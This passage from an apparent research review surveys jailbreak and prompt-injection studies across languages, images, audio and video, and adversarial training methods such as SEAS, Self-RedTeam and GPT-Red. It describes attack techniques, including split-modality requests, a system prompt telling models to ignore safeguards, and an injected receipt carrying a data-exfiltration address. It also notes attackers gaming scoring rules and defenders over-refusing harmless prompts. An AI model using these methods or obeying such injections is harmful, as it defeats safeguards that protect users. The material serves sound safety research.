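The account fits the gradual decline from high-resource to low-resource languages, but the evidence is only correlational. A classifier can find information that the model never uses, and it may have learned the vocabulary that separates the twins rather than harmfulness. Ifebi and colleagues did not test the account directly by altering the internal signals to see whether refusals returned. One of their measures also gave opposite results in different models. Languages with a stronger harm signal had a weaker refusal signal in Llama and Aya but a stronger one in Qwen.

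The two kinds of failure also differ in how dangerous they are. A model that understands a harmful Hindi request and fails to refuse it is a greater risk than one that can't distinguish a harmful Zulu prompt from a harmless one, even if the Hindi attacks succeed less often. The model given the Zulu prompts may understand little of either kind, in which case it is unlikely to give useful help.

### Mixing languages within one prompt

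Code-switching had looked effective in earlier tests. CSRT, a 2024 framework, uses a language model to combine up to ten languages in a prompt. It produced 46.7% more successful attacks than English alone, and *Code Mixologist* (2026), a survey of mixed-language models, notes that success rose with the number of languages. In another test, attacks that randomly translated individual words succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 40% on GPT-4.

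These experiments change many things at once. A model that rewrites a prompt in several languages may also soften it, and a random mixture doesn't show which words matter. In October 2026, Zhou, Yao and colleagues set up a more controlled comparison in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. They split each prompt into the request, such as "write a guide", and the content requested, such as "bake bread". A translation program then translated one or both parts into Spanish or Chinese, while the connecting words stayed in English.

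The main comparison is between translating only the request and translating only the harmful content. The table shows how many percentage points higher each model's refusal rate was when only the request was translated. The last two columns give the share of replies that the judge labeled unsafe.

| Target | Refusals, all English | Difference, Spanish | Difference, Chinese | Unsafe, all English | Unsafe, harmful content in Spanish |
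|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | +5.3 | +5.3 | 3.2% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | +5.3 | −0.5 | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | +0.5 | +1.6 | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | +13.7 | +2.6 | 11.1% | 22.6% |

Most of the differences are small. After a correction for multiple tests, none of the four differences for Gemini and DeepSeek, the two models in the original plan, was statistically significant. Mistral's 13.7-point difference in Spanish was significant (95% interval 8.4 to 18.9), but Zhou and colleagues added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini only after seeing the first results.

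Even the Mistral result doesn't prove that a model is more easily misled when the harmful part is in another language, because translating that part also changes more of the prompt than translating the request does. The harmful part averages 14 characters in Chinese, and the request averages 6. A further test could translate equal amounts of text from each part.

GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the time in every combination, which is the best evidence here that a recent model can resist attacks that use simple language mixing. But Spanish and Chinese are both high-resource languages, and the prompts were fixed.

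The results also cover a narrower range of harms than the original sample. Of the 300 harmful behaviours in that sample, 190 remained after screening, which kept a behaviour only if a checking model confirmed that all nine versions had kept their original meaning. All 45 copyright behaviours dropped out, as did 17 of the 20 about chemical and biological harm. Some of these exclusions were plainly due to failures of the checking model. It marked 24 copyright prompts as having lost their meaning when they were still word for word the English originals, and it returned no verdict for most of the chemical and biological prompts that were rejected.

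Judgments of the replies were more reliable. Two people labelled 185 of the replies without seeing the judges' verdicts or knowing which model had replied. They agreed on whether the reply was a refusal in 183 cases, and the main judge matched the final human labels in 182. On whether the reply was unsafe, it matched them in 178. Six of its seven errors were harmless replies marked unsafe, a large number given that people found only 15 unsafe replies in the sample.

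### Official tests in ten languages

Governments have run multilingual tests too. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025) announced a joint test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in nine languages besides English, and native speakers checked them.

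The gap between English and other languages was smaller than in MM-ART. People rated 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of English. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks and prompt injections. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of those attempts acceptably. But on privacy, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

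The exercise used fixed prompts and mostly ran each once, but people rated the replies in the original language, which MM-ART's judge never saw.

### Judges outside English

The institutes also had a model judge the same replies, and its verdicts differed from the human ones in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The judge's most common mistake was to accept a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Japanese again had weak results despite its plentiful training data.

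Other studies have found similar weaknesses in judges. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), which tested whether models would spread false claims, judges agreed with people more than 85% of the time in most languages but less often in Igbo. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites very low agreement in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. Differences in success rates between languages can therefore partly reflect how well the judge works in each language.

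MM-ART avoids this by translating every reply into English, but its results still depend on which model judges the replies. When Singhania and colleagues replaced Claude with Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe content, success rates fell to between a fifth and a quarter of their previous level. Their review found that Llama Guard had missed many unsafe replies. Both judges still rated replies in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese as less safe overall than those in the European languages, so that pattern is more reliable than the success rates themselves.

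### How translation errors change the result

Bad translation can make an attack look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on what the judge counts as success. In a hypothetical example, a model would give harmful help with 40% of well-translated requests, but the translation program garbles 30% of all requests. If the judge counts only harmful help, the measured success rate is 28% (40% of the remaining 70%). If the judge counts every non-refusal, and the model answers every garbled request with something irrelevant, the rate is 58% (28% plus 30%).

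Some translation errors are easy to spot, such as "violence or harm" becoming "violence or violence" in one of Minionese's own French examples. Others change how serious a request sounds, and a translated reply can lose or gain harmful details before it reaches the judge. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) therefore treats translation as a design choice that affects the result.

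Marx and Dunaiski believe translation quality is the main reason their attacks did worse in isiXhosa and isiZulu. Better-translated attacks succeeded more often, and replies in both languages were more often irrelevant or nonsensical. The researchers then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves.

| Language | Script (machine-translated except in English) | Native speaker |
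|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

The native speakers did better than the scripts, but this is weak evidence about translation. The success rate in English rose by 15 points, more than in isiXhosa or isiZulu, even though English needed no translation. Unlike the scripts, the speakers could adapt to the model's replies, which alone might explain the gains. They also attacked only three of the seven models. A better test would give every model the same scripts in both machine and human translation.

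Singhania and colleagues ran a test of this kind with MultiJail's opening messages in Italian, Arabic, Thai and Bengali. The success rates for human and machine translations differed by less than 5 points. Machine translations had slightly higher rates in most cases but lower rates in Bengali, the only low-resource language of the four. This is the best direct evidence for machine translation. However, it covers only the first turn, and errors could accumulate over a conversation.

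Machine translation also has practical advantages. Having people translate hundreds of conversations for every new model would be slow and expensive, and the attacker and judge both work best in English. In one study that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed, translating text into English before checking it for toxicity worked better for most low-resource languages than using a multilingual classifier. Machine-translated attacks are also realistic, since anyone who wants to exploit a language they don't speak will probably use the same tools. Machine translation seems good enough for testing whether a model still refuses requests in another language, as long as the software handles that language well. In isiXhosa or Guaraní, though, a low attack success rate could just mean that the model didn't understand the request.

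### Harms that translated English prompts miss

Even perfectly translated prompts test only for harms that someone thought of in English. One study in Lemofouet and colleagues' review found that GPT-OSS-20B, when used in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. A tester who doesn't know those products probably wouldn't ask about them, and an English-speaking judge might not notice the mistake.

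Translated prompts can also fail to test what they were meant to test. One of the institutes' tests involved copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team noted that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful for the people they had in mind.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, argues that automated attackers lack the cultural norms and idioms needed to write realistic prompts. People with that knowledge can find many failures. In a red-teaming challenge in Singapore, more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries drew over 1,000 stereotypes from models in regional languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The Forum, an industry body, recommends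 having native speakers write the tests and checking judges separately in each language. Few people have both the language skills and the technical expertise to write tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

Automation can still help once local people have supplied examples. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak test for African languages, has a model write code-switched prompts from three examples that native speakers wrote or checked. MM-ART could work similarly, since its attacker already imitates five human examples. If those examples came from Hausa speakers, MM-ART could search for harms like the one involving local products, although its attacker and judge would still receive them only in English translation.

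## Experiments with images, audio and video

Nearly all the attacks described so far reach the target as written text. Many models also accept images, sound and video, which are converted into numbers differently. A model breaks typed text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. For a photograph of the same words, a component called a vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and produces lists of numbers that the language model processes alongside the text. Audio encoders similarly convert sound.

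A photographed or spoken request can mean the same as a typed one but be represented quite differently inside the model, so a model that learned to refuse from typed examples may fail to refuse it. *Beyond Text* (2025) reports that some models produced no harmful replies to written prompts but had a 74% attack success rate when the same content was presented as images or audio.

### Three kinds of attack

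The simplest attack turns the request into a picture of text or a recording of speech. FigStep (2023) puts the text of a harmful request on a plain background and relies on the model's ability to read it. The attacker needs only black-box access.

Other attacks split a harmful instruction between inputs. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark, puts part of the instruction in an image and the rest in the accompanying text. The target model has to combine the two parts to recognise the request, and a filter that checks each part separately may miss it. This type of attack also needs only black-box access.

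The most technical attacks make small changes to the pixels or the sound wave. The attacker starts with an image *v* and a text *t*, and looks for an altered image *v′* that makes a chosen harmful reply *y* as likely as possible. For images alone, the definition in *OpenRT* comes down to

$$\min_{v'}\;-\log p(y\mid v',t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert v'-v\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where ε is the most that any pixel value may change. Calculating the best change requires the model's parameters, as GCG does for text. An attacker without them can try a transfer attack from an open-weight model or make changes at random.

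Even with full access, the altered image may work only with certain text. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tested whether such changes could make safety filters flag harmless images. When each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, could change by at most 8, an existing method fooled the filter Llama Guard 3 Vision on one set of images 95.2% of the time with the prompts used to compute the changes. The rate fell to 56.3% with general questions about the image and 64.3% with realistic requests. Doubling the permitted change raised both lower rates by only about 5 percentage points.

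### One method on text, images and audio

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested much the same black-box attack with text, images and audio. Their program makes random changes to a harmful request and resubmits it until the target gives a harmful reply or the attempts run out. For text, it scrambles letters and varies capitalisation. For images, it varies the font, size, colour and position of the written request, and for audio, it varies features such as speed, pitch and background noise. The researchers used 159 HarmBench requests and checked every apparent success by hand.

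Within 7,200 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 87% of requests sent to GPT-4o as text and 56% of those sent as images. Its success rate was lower with images than with text on every model tested with both. With audio, the rate ranged from 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 87% on DiVA, an open-source model. The audio rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro was 10 percentage points higher than the text rate.

These gaps are weak evidence about which form is safest. Changing a font isn't equivalent to scrambling letters, so the attack may have been stronger in one form than another. The team also used GPT-4o's low-fidelity image setting, which may have caused the model to misread some requests.

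With 500 attempts per request, randomly varied text succeeded 56% of the time on GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for resending the original. But a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time, so many successes also depended on random variation in the target's replies. Hughes and colleagues used a power law to forecast the success rate with more attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) later found that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law, which makes long-range forecasts less reliable.

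### Seven languages and four input forms

Derner and Batistič (2025) combined images with translation in *Beyond Words*. They drew three samples of 140 harmful prompts from the public AttaQ collection, taking 20 per sample from each of seven categories, such as deception and violence. They machine-translated the English prompts into Czech, German, Spanish, French, Slovenian and Valencian.

Each prompt went to the target in four forms:

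- plain text
- text preceded by a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to ignore its safeguards
- an image of the prompt in black letters on white, with no other text
- the same image preceded by that system prompt

The targets were GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2-VL-72B. GPT-4o judged separately whether each reply was harmful and whether it was a refusal. The researchers checked some of the verdicts. The table gives the average success rates without the system prompt.

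| Language | GPT-4.1-mini, text | GPT-4.1-mini, image | Llama 4 Scout, text | Llama 4 Scout, image | Qwen2-VL, text | Qwen2-VL, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 5% | 11% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Spanish | 1% | 10% | 2% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| French | 1% | 13% | 4% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| German | 2% | 19% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| Czech | 1% | 15% | 4% | 19% | 2% | 22% |
| Slovenian | 2% | 21% | 5% | 22% | 9% | 29% |
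| Valencian | 1% | 32% | 3% | 6% | 5% | 16% |

Images raised the success rate in 19 of the 21 comparisons. Both exceptions were on Llama 4 Scout, where the rate stayed the same in German and fell from 11% to 4% in English. With the system prompt, images again lowered the rate on that model in English, from 21% to 14%, and lowered it by one percentage point in Spanish and Valencian.

The results for GPT-4.1-mini show why it helps to test languages and images together. Its rates were almost identical in all seven languages with text, but with images they ranged from 5% in English to 32% in Valencian.

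Adding the system prompt to an image lowered attack success on GPT-4.1-mini in six of the seven languages but raised it on Llama 4 Scout in six. Derner and Batistič suggest that an overt jailbreak attempt may sometimes trigger a model's safeguards.

The extra answers a model gave when it refused less often weren't always harmful. When Slovenian prompts were given to GPT-4.1-mini as images, its refusal rate fell by 25 points, from 79% to 54%, while the attack success rate rose by 19 points. At least a quarter of its replies to these images were neither refusals nor harmful. Some of those may have come from a misread image or a bad translation, but it isn't possible to tell from the refusal and harmfulness labels alone.

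### OpenRT's comparison of image attacks

The images in that experiment were as plain as possible. *OpenRT* compares more elaborate attacks in one framework, where researchers can swap the target, data set, attack or judge without rebuilding the rest. It includes 37 attacks, and the researchers tested 20 models, ten of them with images. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the attacks, an image generator supplied pictures, and GPT-4o mini scored the replies from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as success.

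The table compares four image attacks with X-Teaming, which uses text conversations. MML encodes a request in an image and gives instructions for decoding it in the accompanying text. JOOD transforms images so that they don't resemble a model's training data. IDEATOR uses a vision-language model to design both the text and the image.

| Attack | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
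|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| MML | 68.0% | 4.5% | 75.0% | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| JOOD | 62.5% | 65.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| IDEATOR | 73.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| X-Teaming (text) | 95.5% | 75.5% | 47.5% | 86.5% | 86.0% |

A simple picture of a request rarely works on four of these five models. But resistance to one image attack is a poor predictor of resistance to another. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, MML's success rate fell from 68.0% to 4.5%, while JOOD's rose slightly.

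*OpenRT* concludes that images often bypass safeguards built for text. Its results only partly support this, because the text and image attacks differ in much more than their format. Several text attacks had higher success rates than every image attack on GPT-5.2, but MML, an image attack, had the highest success rate of any attack tested on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Newer systems choose combinations of tactics automatically. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 30 tactics, half for text and half for images. For each request, a language model picks three text tactics and three image tactics, and other models then write the prompt and generate the picture. The average success rate across five target models was 95.48%. Some of that success comes from repetition, because the program keeps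 querying a target until it succeeds or reaches its limit.

### Adding images to a conversation

Adding images can also make a text attack less effective. *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of adding generated pictures to Chain of Attack, one of the multi-turn text attacks in MT-JailBench. The attack's average success rate on three open-weight models fell from 70.6% to 57.2%. On Llama 3.2 Vision it halved, from 63.3% to 31.7%, apparently because the model recognised the harmful content of the pictures.

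The MAPA attack decides at each turn whether a picture helps. It tries three versions of every message: the text alone, the text with a generated picture, and a milder text whose harmful ideas appear only in the picture. If none succeeds, MAPA keeps the reply closest in meaning to the harmful goal. It then moves on, rewrites the message or goes back a turn, using a modified version of Chain of Attack's rules. It tries up to three conversations per request, using each failure to plan the next.

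MAPA succeeded on 96.7% of 60 HarmBench requests, averaged over the same three models. Its lead over Chain of Attack fell from 26 points under the original settings to about 12 when both had similar numbers of queries, because Chain of Attack's average rose to 85.0%.

The researchers then removed parts of MAPA and ran each version on 30 requests.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 88.9% |
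| Full method, text only | 82.2% |
| Three conversations, without learning from failures | 84.4% |
| No rewriting or going back | 76.7% |
| One conversation, choosing among all three versions | 80.0% |
| One conversation, text only | 72.2% |
| One conversation, always text and picture | 62.2% |
| One conversation, always milder text and picture | 47.8% |

Always adding a picture worked worse than never adding one. Choosing at each turn whether to add one worked best, but this full method had only 6 more successes than its text-only version in 90 trials (30 requests on each of three models). The full method also gives the attacker three attempts per turn instead of one, which could account for the difference. A fairer control would let the text-only version try three different wordings at each turn.

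### Speech and other sounds

*ARENA* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker for models that accept audio. It splits a request between a typed question that looks harmless and an audio clip that supplies the missing context. The clip can be speech or another sound, such as an explosion. An attacker model, trained on 2,000 examples, writes the question and a script or description for the clip, and a sound generator produces the audio.

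A filter rejects any question that looks harmful by itself. The target first describes the audio, then answers the question. One judge gives the attacker feedback, such as whether the target misidentified the clip or refused, and the attacker can revise the attack up to 30 times. A separate judge scores only the final version and counts it as a success only if the target recognised the audio and gave harmful, usable help based on it.

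On 520 requests kept out of training, ARENA succeeded 87.9% of the time against Audio Flamingo 3, 75.4% against GPT-Audio, 71.5% against Qwen2-Audio and 68.1% against MiMo-Audio. Two fixed sets of audio attacks never succeeded more than 31.2% of the time. Most of ARENA's lead came from revising its attacks, since its first attempts succeeded 23% to 30% of the time on the three open-weight models.

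The exact recording also mattered. Generating 16 versions of a sound from the same description, instead of one, raised the attack success rate from 49% to 85% on MiMo-Audio. A fixed test with one clip per request can therefore miss weaknesses, although 16 clips also give the attacker 16 chances. To show that sound itself makes these models easier to attack, researchers would have to test the content of each clip as text and compare the results.

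Speech can also carry information that a transcript leaves out. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) presents attacks that use tone, rhythm and emotion, on the theory that models respond to these cues as social signals.

### Models that generate images and video

An attack on a model that produces pictures can get past its refusals and still fail to produce the requested image. *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (2026) tests image-editing models by dividing a harmful edit among several cues. It counts an attack as successful if the model returns any edited image, even one with the wrong edit. It separately measures whether the model made the requested change and how harmful the result is. Some models misread the original picture, and others combined the cues incorrectly or couldn't render the text that the edit required.

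Video generators have similar problems. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) altered harmful prompts by translating them into Chinese and by using a search algorithm to steer their meaning towards a harmful concept. Both methods lowered the quality of the videos because the models followed the altered prompts poorly. On one model, Open-Sora-Plan, altered prompts about self-harm got past the text filter and scored about as high as the originals. A test that checked only whether prompts passed the filter would not have shown whether altering them lowered video quality.

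### Prompt injections inside images

OpenAI included images in the training of GPT-Red, the attacker that learns alongside the models it attacks. In the image environments, GPT-Red can use an image generator and must submit its attack as a finished picture. Some targets operate a computer by looking at screenshots, and GPT-Red can alter only one region chosen in advance, such as a banner advertisement or a comment box. Other targets search the web or retrieve documents, and GPT-Red can add an image to the results or replace one.

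A replacement must keep the facts, labels and values that the target needs for the user's task, because the target should ignore the planted instruction and still finish that task. In one example, GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt that included an address for sending out private data.

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on multimodal environments, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. Its strong results with text injections may therefore not extend to images.

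Planting an instruction in an image can make it less effective than planting it in text. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (November 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues gave six models 191 documents, both as text and as page images, with the same commands planted in each version. A command to add a marker after the answer worked on GPT-5-nano 78% of the time in text and never in images. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it worked 94% of the time in text and 47% in images. But Qwen3-VL-8B still followed a command to replace its whole answer 78% of the time in images, compared with 99% in text.

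The protection also depended on how the command was presented. Enlarging the type and raising the page's resolution each increased Qwen's compliance with the replacement command by more than 25 points. When the attacker could try eight wordings, images worked almost as well as text on Qwen and Gemini for the commands to add a marker or change the answer's format, but not on GPT-5-nano.

These results seem to contradict those of Derner and Batistič, whose images usually helped the attacker. One possible explanation for both is that behaviour learned from text carries over only partly to images, so a model may be less likely to refuse a harmful request in a picture and also less likely to obey a command planted in one.

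### Telling safety from misreading

As with low-resource languages, a low success rate for images may just mean that the target didn't understand them. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) found lower success for riddles in pictures than for the same kind of riddle in text, and concluded that the models had misunderstood the pictures more often.

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, built a control for this. They turned 972 harmful requests into 24 forms using text, images, audio and video. Alongside each harmful request, a separate harmless question asks the target to describe the input. Five judge models vote on whether the description matches the original content, and the success rate covers only the inputs that the target understood:

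$$\text{conditional success rate}=\frac{\text{harmful replies to understood inputs}}{\text{understood inputs}}$$

Suppose a model understands all of 100 typed requests and gives harmful help with 30. When the same requests arrive as images, it understands 40 and gives harmful help with 20 of those. The attack success rate among the requests it understood rises from 30% to 50%, even though the rate across all 100 requests falls from 30% to 20%, which makes images look safer.

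With this control, Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful replies to 3.9% of inputs in a single medium, 20.5% of those that paired text with one other medium, and 28.8% of those that combined text, sound, and either pictures or video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose only from 7.3% to 11.3%. In an ordinary test, a model's failure to understand the more complex inputs could hide the risk, but this control rules that out.

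The control has a weakness, because a model may understand only the simplest images, and those may also be the easiest or hardest to refuse. A better comparison would use only the requests that the model understood in every form. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison using the 46 documents on which Qwen answered the user's question perfectly, both when the document was given as text and when it was given as images. On these documents, the command to add a marker still worked far more often in text (72.4%) than in images (3.4%).

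The experiments also tested whether models could transcribe the pages and identify the commands, because answering a question about a page doesn't prove that the model read the command on it. The models could often do both for commands they had not obeyed. They also obeyed the planted command more often on the same pages when the user authorised it. At least some of the attacks therefore failed even though the models had read the commands.

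## Experiments that train models on generated attacks

Attacks found by automated red-teaming can also be used for adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks until it learns to resist them. It is hard to tell whether the model has become safer in general or has only learned to recognise the attacks it was trained on.

### Training on a fixed set

The simplest approach is to collect attacks once and train on them. Samvelyan and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times against Llama 2 7B, producing 15 full grids of 100 prompts each. A larger Llama 2 model wrote a safe refusal for each of the 1,200 prompts in 12 of the grids, and the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on these pairs. The share of the 300 prompts in the other three grids that drew unsafe answers fell from 92% before training to 0.3% afterwards.

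Those 300 prompts came from the same program as the training prompts and covered the same risk categories and attack styles. When the researchers ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the prompts in the final grid succeeded. Training had more than halved the success rate of a fresh search, but the 0.3% figure greatly overstated the model's robustness. Training also reduced the success rate of a different attacker, the refinement method PAIR, from 14% to zero, though PAIR had seldom worked on this model before training.

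The gap between 0.3% and 39% is a case of overfitting. A model can learn to refuse its training attacks by detecting features they share, such as a type of role play, without getting better at recognising harmful requests. Test prompts from the same source have the same features, so the model refuses those too. An attacker that sees the refusals can drop the features that trigger them.

Morasso and colleagues found that the size of this gap depends on the model. They paired 300 successful prompts from their persona-based attackers with refusals that named the harmful goal and the strategies used, then trained small add-on components on these pairs for three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. On a fixed test of 400 HarmBench prompts, the models caught 26% to 36% before the training and 96% to 100% after it.

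The persona method then generated new attacks against the trained models. With Granite 3.3 8B as both attacker and target, the method's success rate fell from 100% to 33.7%, and it needed about five times as many queries. Qwen 3.5 9B also became much harder to break. The success rate against Llama 3.1 8B barely fell, although the attackers needed two to four times as many queries. On the fixed test alone, all three models would have seemed well protected.

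### Repeated rounds in SEAS

If a fresh search still finds weaknesses, a developer can train on the new attacks and search again. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) ran three such rounds. The attacker and target both started from Llama 3 8B, and the target had no safety training at the start. In each round, the attacker wrote five prompts from each of 5,000 seeds, and the target answered every prompt five times. A judge model, Llama Guard 2, classified the 125,000 replies as safe or unsafe.

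Both models then learned from pairs of examples. The attacker's pairs contained a prompt that had worked and one that had failed. The target's pairs contained a safe reply *r*₀ and an unsafe reply *r*₁ to the same prompt *p*. For each pair, training reduced the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(r_0\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r_0\mid p)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(r_1\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r_1\mid p)}\right)$$

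Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, π_old is the probability before the round, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the safe reply becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one. After one round of training on both safe and unsafe replies, attacks on a test set of 2,000 prompts succeeded 21.4% of the time, compared with 67.9% when the target had trained only on safe replies.

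Three automated rounds cut the rate on that test set from 62.2% to 7.0%, close to the 5.5% for Meta's own safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B. The results were less encouraging when Diao and colleagues ran every version of the attacker against every version of the target.

| Attacker | Original target | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
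| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

Each round made the target much better at resisting older attackers, and the original attacker's success rate fell from 54.9% to 3.1%. But the target did not catch up with attackers that had trained for the same number of rounds, which had success rates of 54.9%, 59.0%, 51.5% and 74.0%. The attacker was also becoming more skilled in general. Its success rate against GPT-4, which took no part in the training, rose from 16% to 66%, so the rise to 74.0% doesn't mean that the target was getting weaker.

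Diao and colleagues also trained the original target on the data from all three rounds in a single pass. Its failure rate on the test set was 26.8%, compared with 7.0% for the target trained round by round. This result favours repeated rounds, but the single pass may have done badly because much of the later data consisted of replies by later versions of the target, which the original might never have written.

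### Self-play in Self-RedTeam

In SEAS, each side trains against an opponent that stays fixed for the whole round, whereas self-play updates attacker and defender together after every batch of attacks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles. They began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose safety training had been removed.

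As the attacker, the model receives a seed request, which is harmful half the time, and rewrites it as an attack. It then answers the attack as the defender, without seeing the reasoning behind it. A judge model decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether it was a refusal. The defender earns one reward for a harmless reply and another for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. The attacker's rewards are the reverse, plus a bonus if a harmful seed stays harmful or a harmless seed stays harmless. The harmless seeds are there to stop the defender from learning to refuse everything.

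The main baseline is a defender trained with reinforcement learning on a fixed collection of attacks. Liu and colleagues trained both kinds of defender with and without extra examples of ordinary conversation. The first two columns of the table give attack success rates on two sets of jailbreaks. The third column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered, and the last gives its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

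| Model | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless prompts answered | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.1% | 93.7% | 99.2% | 73.8% |
| Fixed attacks | 69.5% | 54.2% | 94.4% | 44.3% |
| Self-play | 53.6% | 53.7% | 91.8% | 40.9% |
| Fixed attacks, with conversation | 43.2% | 45.2% | 89.4% | 58.4% |
| Self-play, with conversation | 24.0% | 39.6% | 80.6% | 59.2% |
| Meta's safety-trained version | 67.5% | 53.3% | 98.4% | 77.8% |

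According to the paper's abstract, self-play gives a 65.5% improvement on WildJailbreak over training on fixed attacks. That figure matches the fall in attack success rate from 69.5% to 24.0%, but in that comparison only the self-play defender has the conversation data. Self-play lowers the success rate by 44% when both defenders have the data and by 23% when neither does.

Self-play still did better in both fair comparisons, but WildJailbreak also supplied the training seeds. On the DAN attacks, self-play led by only 5.6 points with conversation data and by almost nothing without it. The self-play defender also refused more of the harmless prompts, so some of its extra safety may come from refusing more often in general.

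The experiment does give good evidence of overfitting to fixed attacks. The defender trained on them soon resisted nearly all of them, but did worse than the self-play defender on most external jailbreak tests. Similarly, an attacker trained against a fixed defender repeated itself more as training went on, while the self-play attacker's prompts became more varied.

### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red uses self-play on a far larger scale, and mostly for prompt injection. OpenAI turns the ordinary tasks on which it trains its models, such as searching the web, handling email and writing code, into settings for an attack. OpenAI describes each cycle of training in seven steps:

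1. The program picks a task, the files that go with it and one of several defender models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool the defender uses, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking a password. GPT-Red also gets some background, typically the user's latest message.
3. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender, revises them and submits one. The program discards the practice runs.
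4. The program checks whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. It puts the attack in the chosen place, and the defender carries on with its task from there.
6. It scores both sides.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The practice in step 3 lets the attacker learn from its failures. In a separate test with an untrained attacker, revising one attack over a series of queries worked better than using the same number of queries on unrelated attempts. GPT-Red often gets more information than an outside attacker would, because it can sometimes see everything the defender did and how likely the defender was to write each word.

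Step 4 is meant to stop the attacker from cheating during training, for example by rewriting parts of a tool's output that no outsider could control. GPT-Red is allowed to change only one tool result or a few unprotected files, and programs and language models check that it has changed nothing else. The checks can also limit an attack's length or require the attack to match the tool's usual format. For jailbreaks, they reject prompts that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a translation, since the user would learn nothing new from the answer. They also reject prompts that don't look like something a user would write.

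Some dubious successes pass the checks. In one of OpenAI's examples, the defender's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the scoring program would count as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers often exploit such ambiguities, and training on these cases teaches the defender about the scoring program rather than about real attacks.

The rewards depend on the type of attack. For an injection planted in a document or tool result, GPT-Red is rewarded for achieving its goal within the rules. The defender is rewarded only if it ignores the injection and finishes the user's task, so it can't earn the reward by stopping whenever something looks odd. A direct injection is a chat message meant to override instructions with higher authority, and a program checks whether the defender broke those instructions. For jailbreaks, a judge rates how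 close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it.

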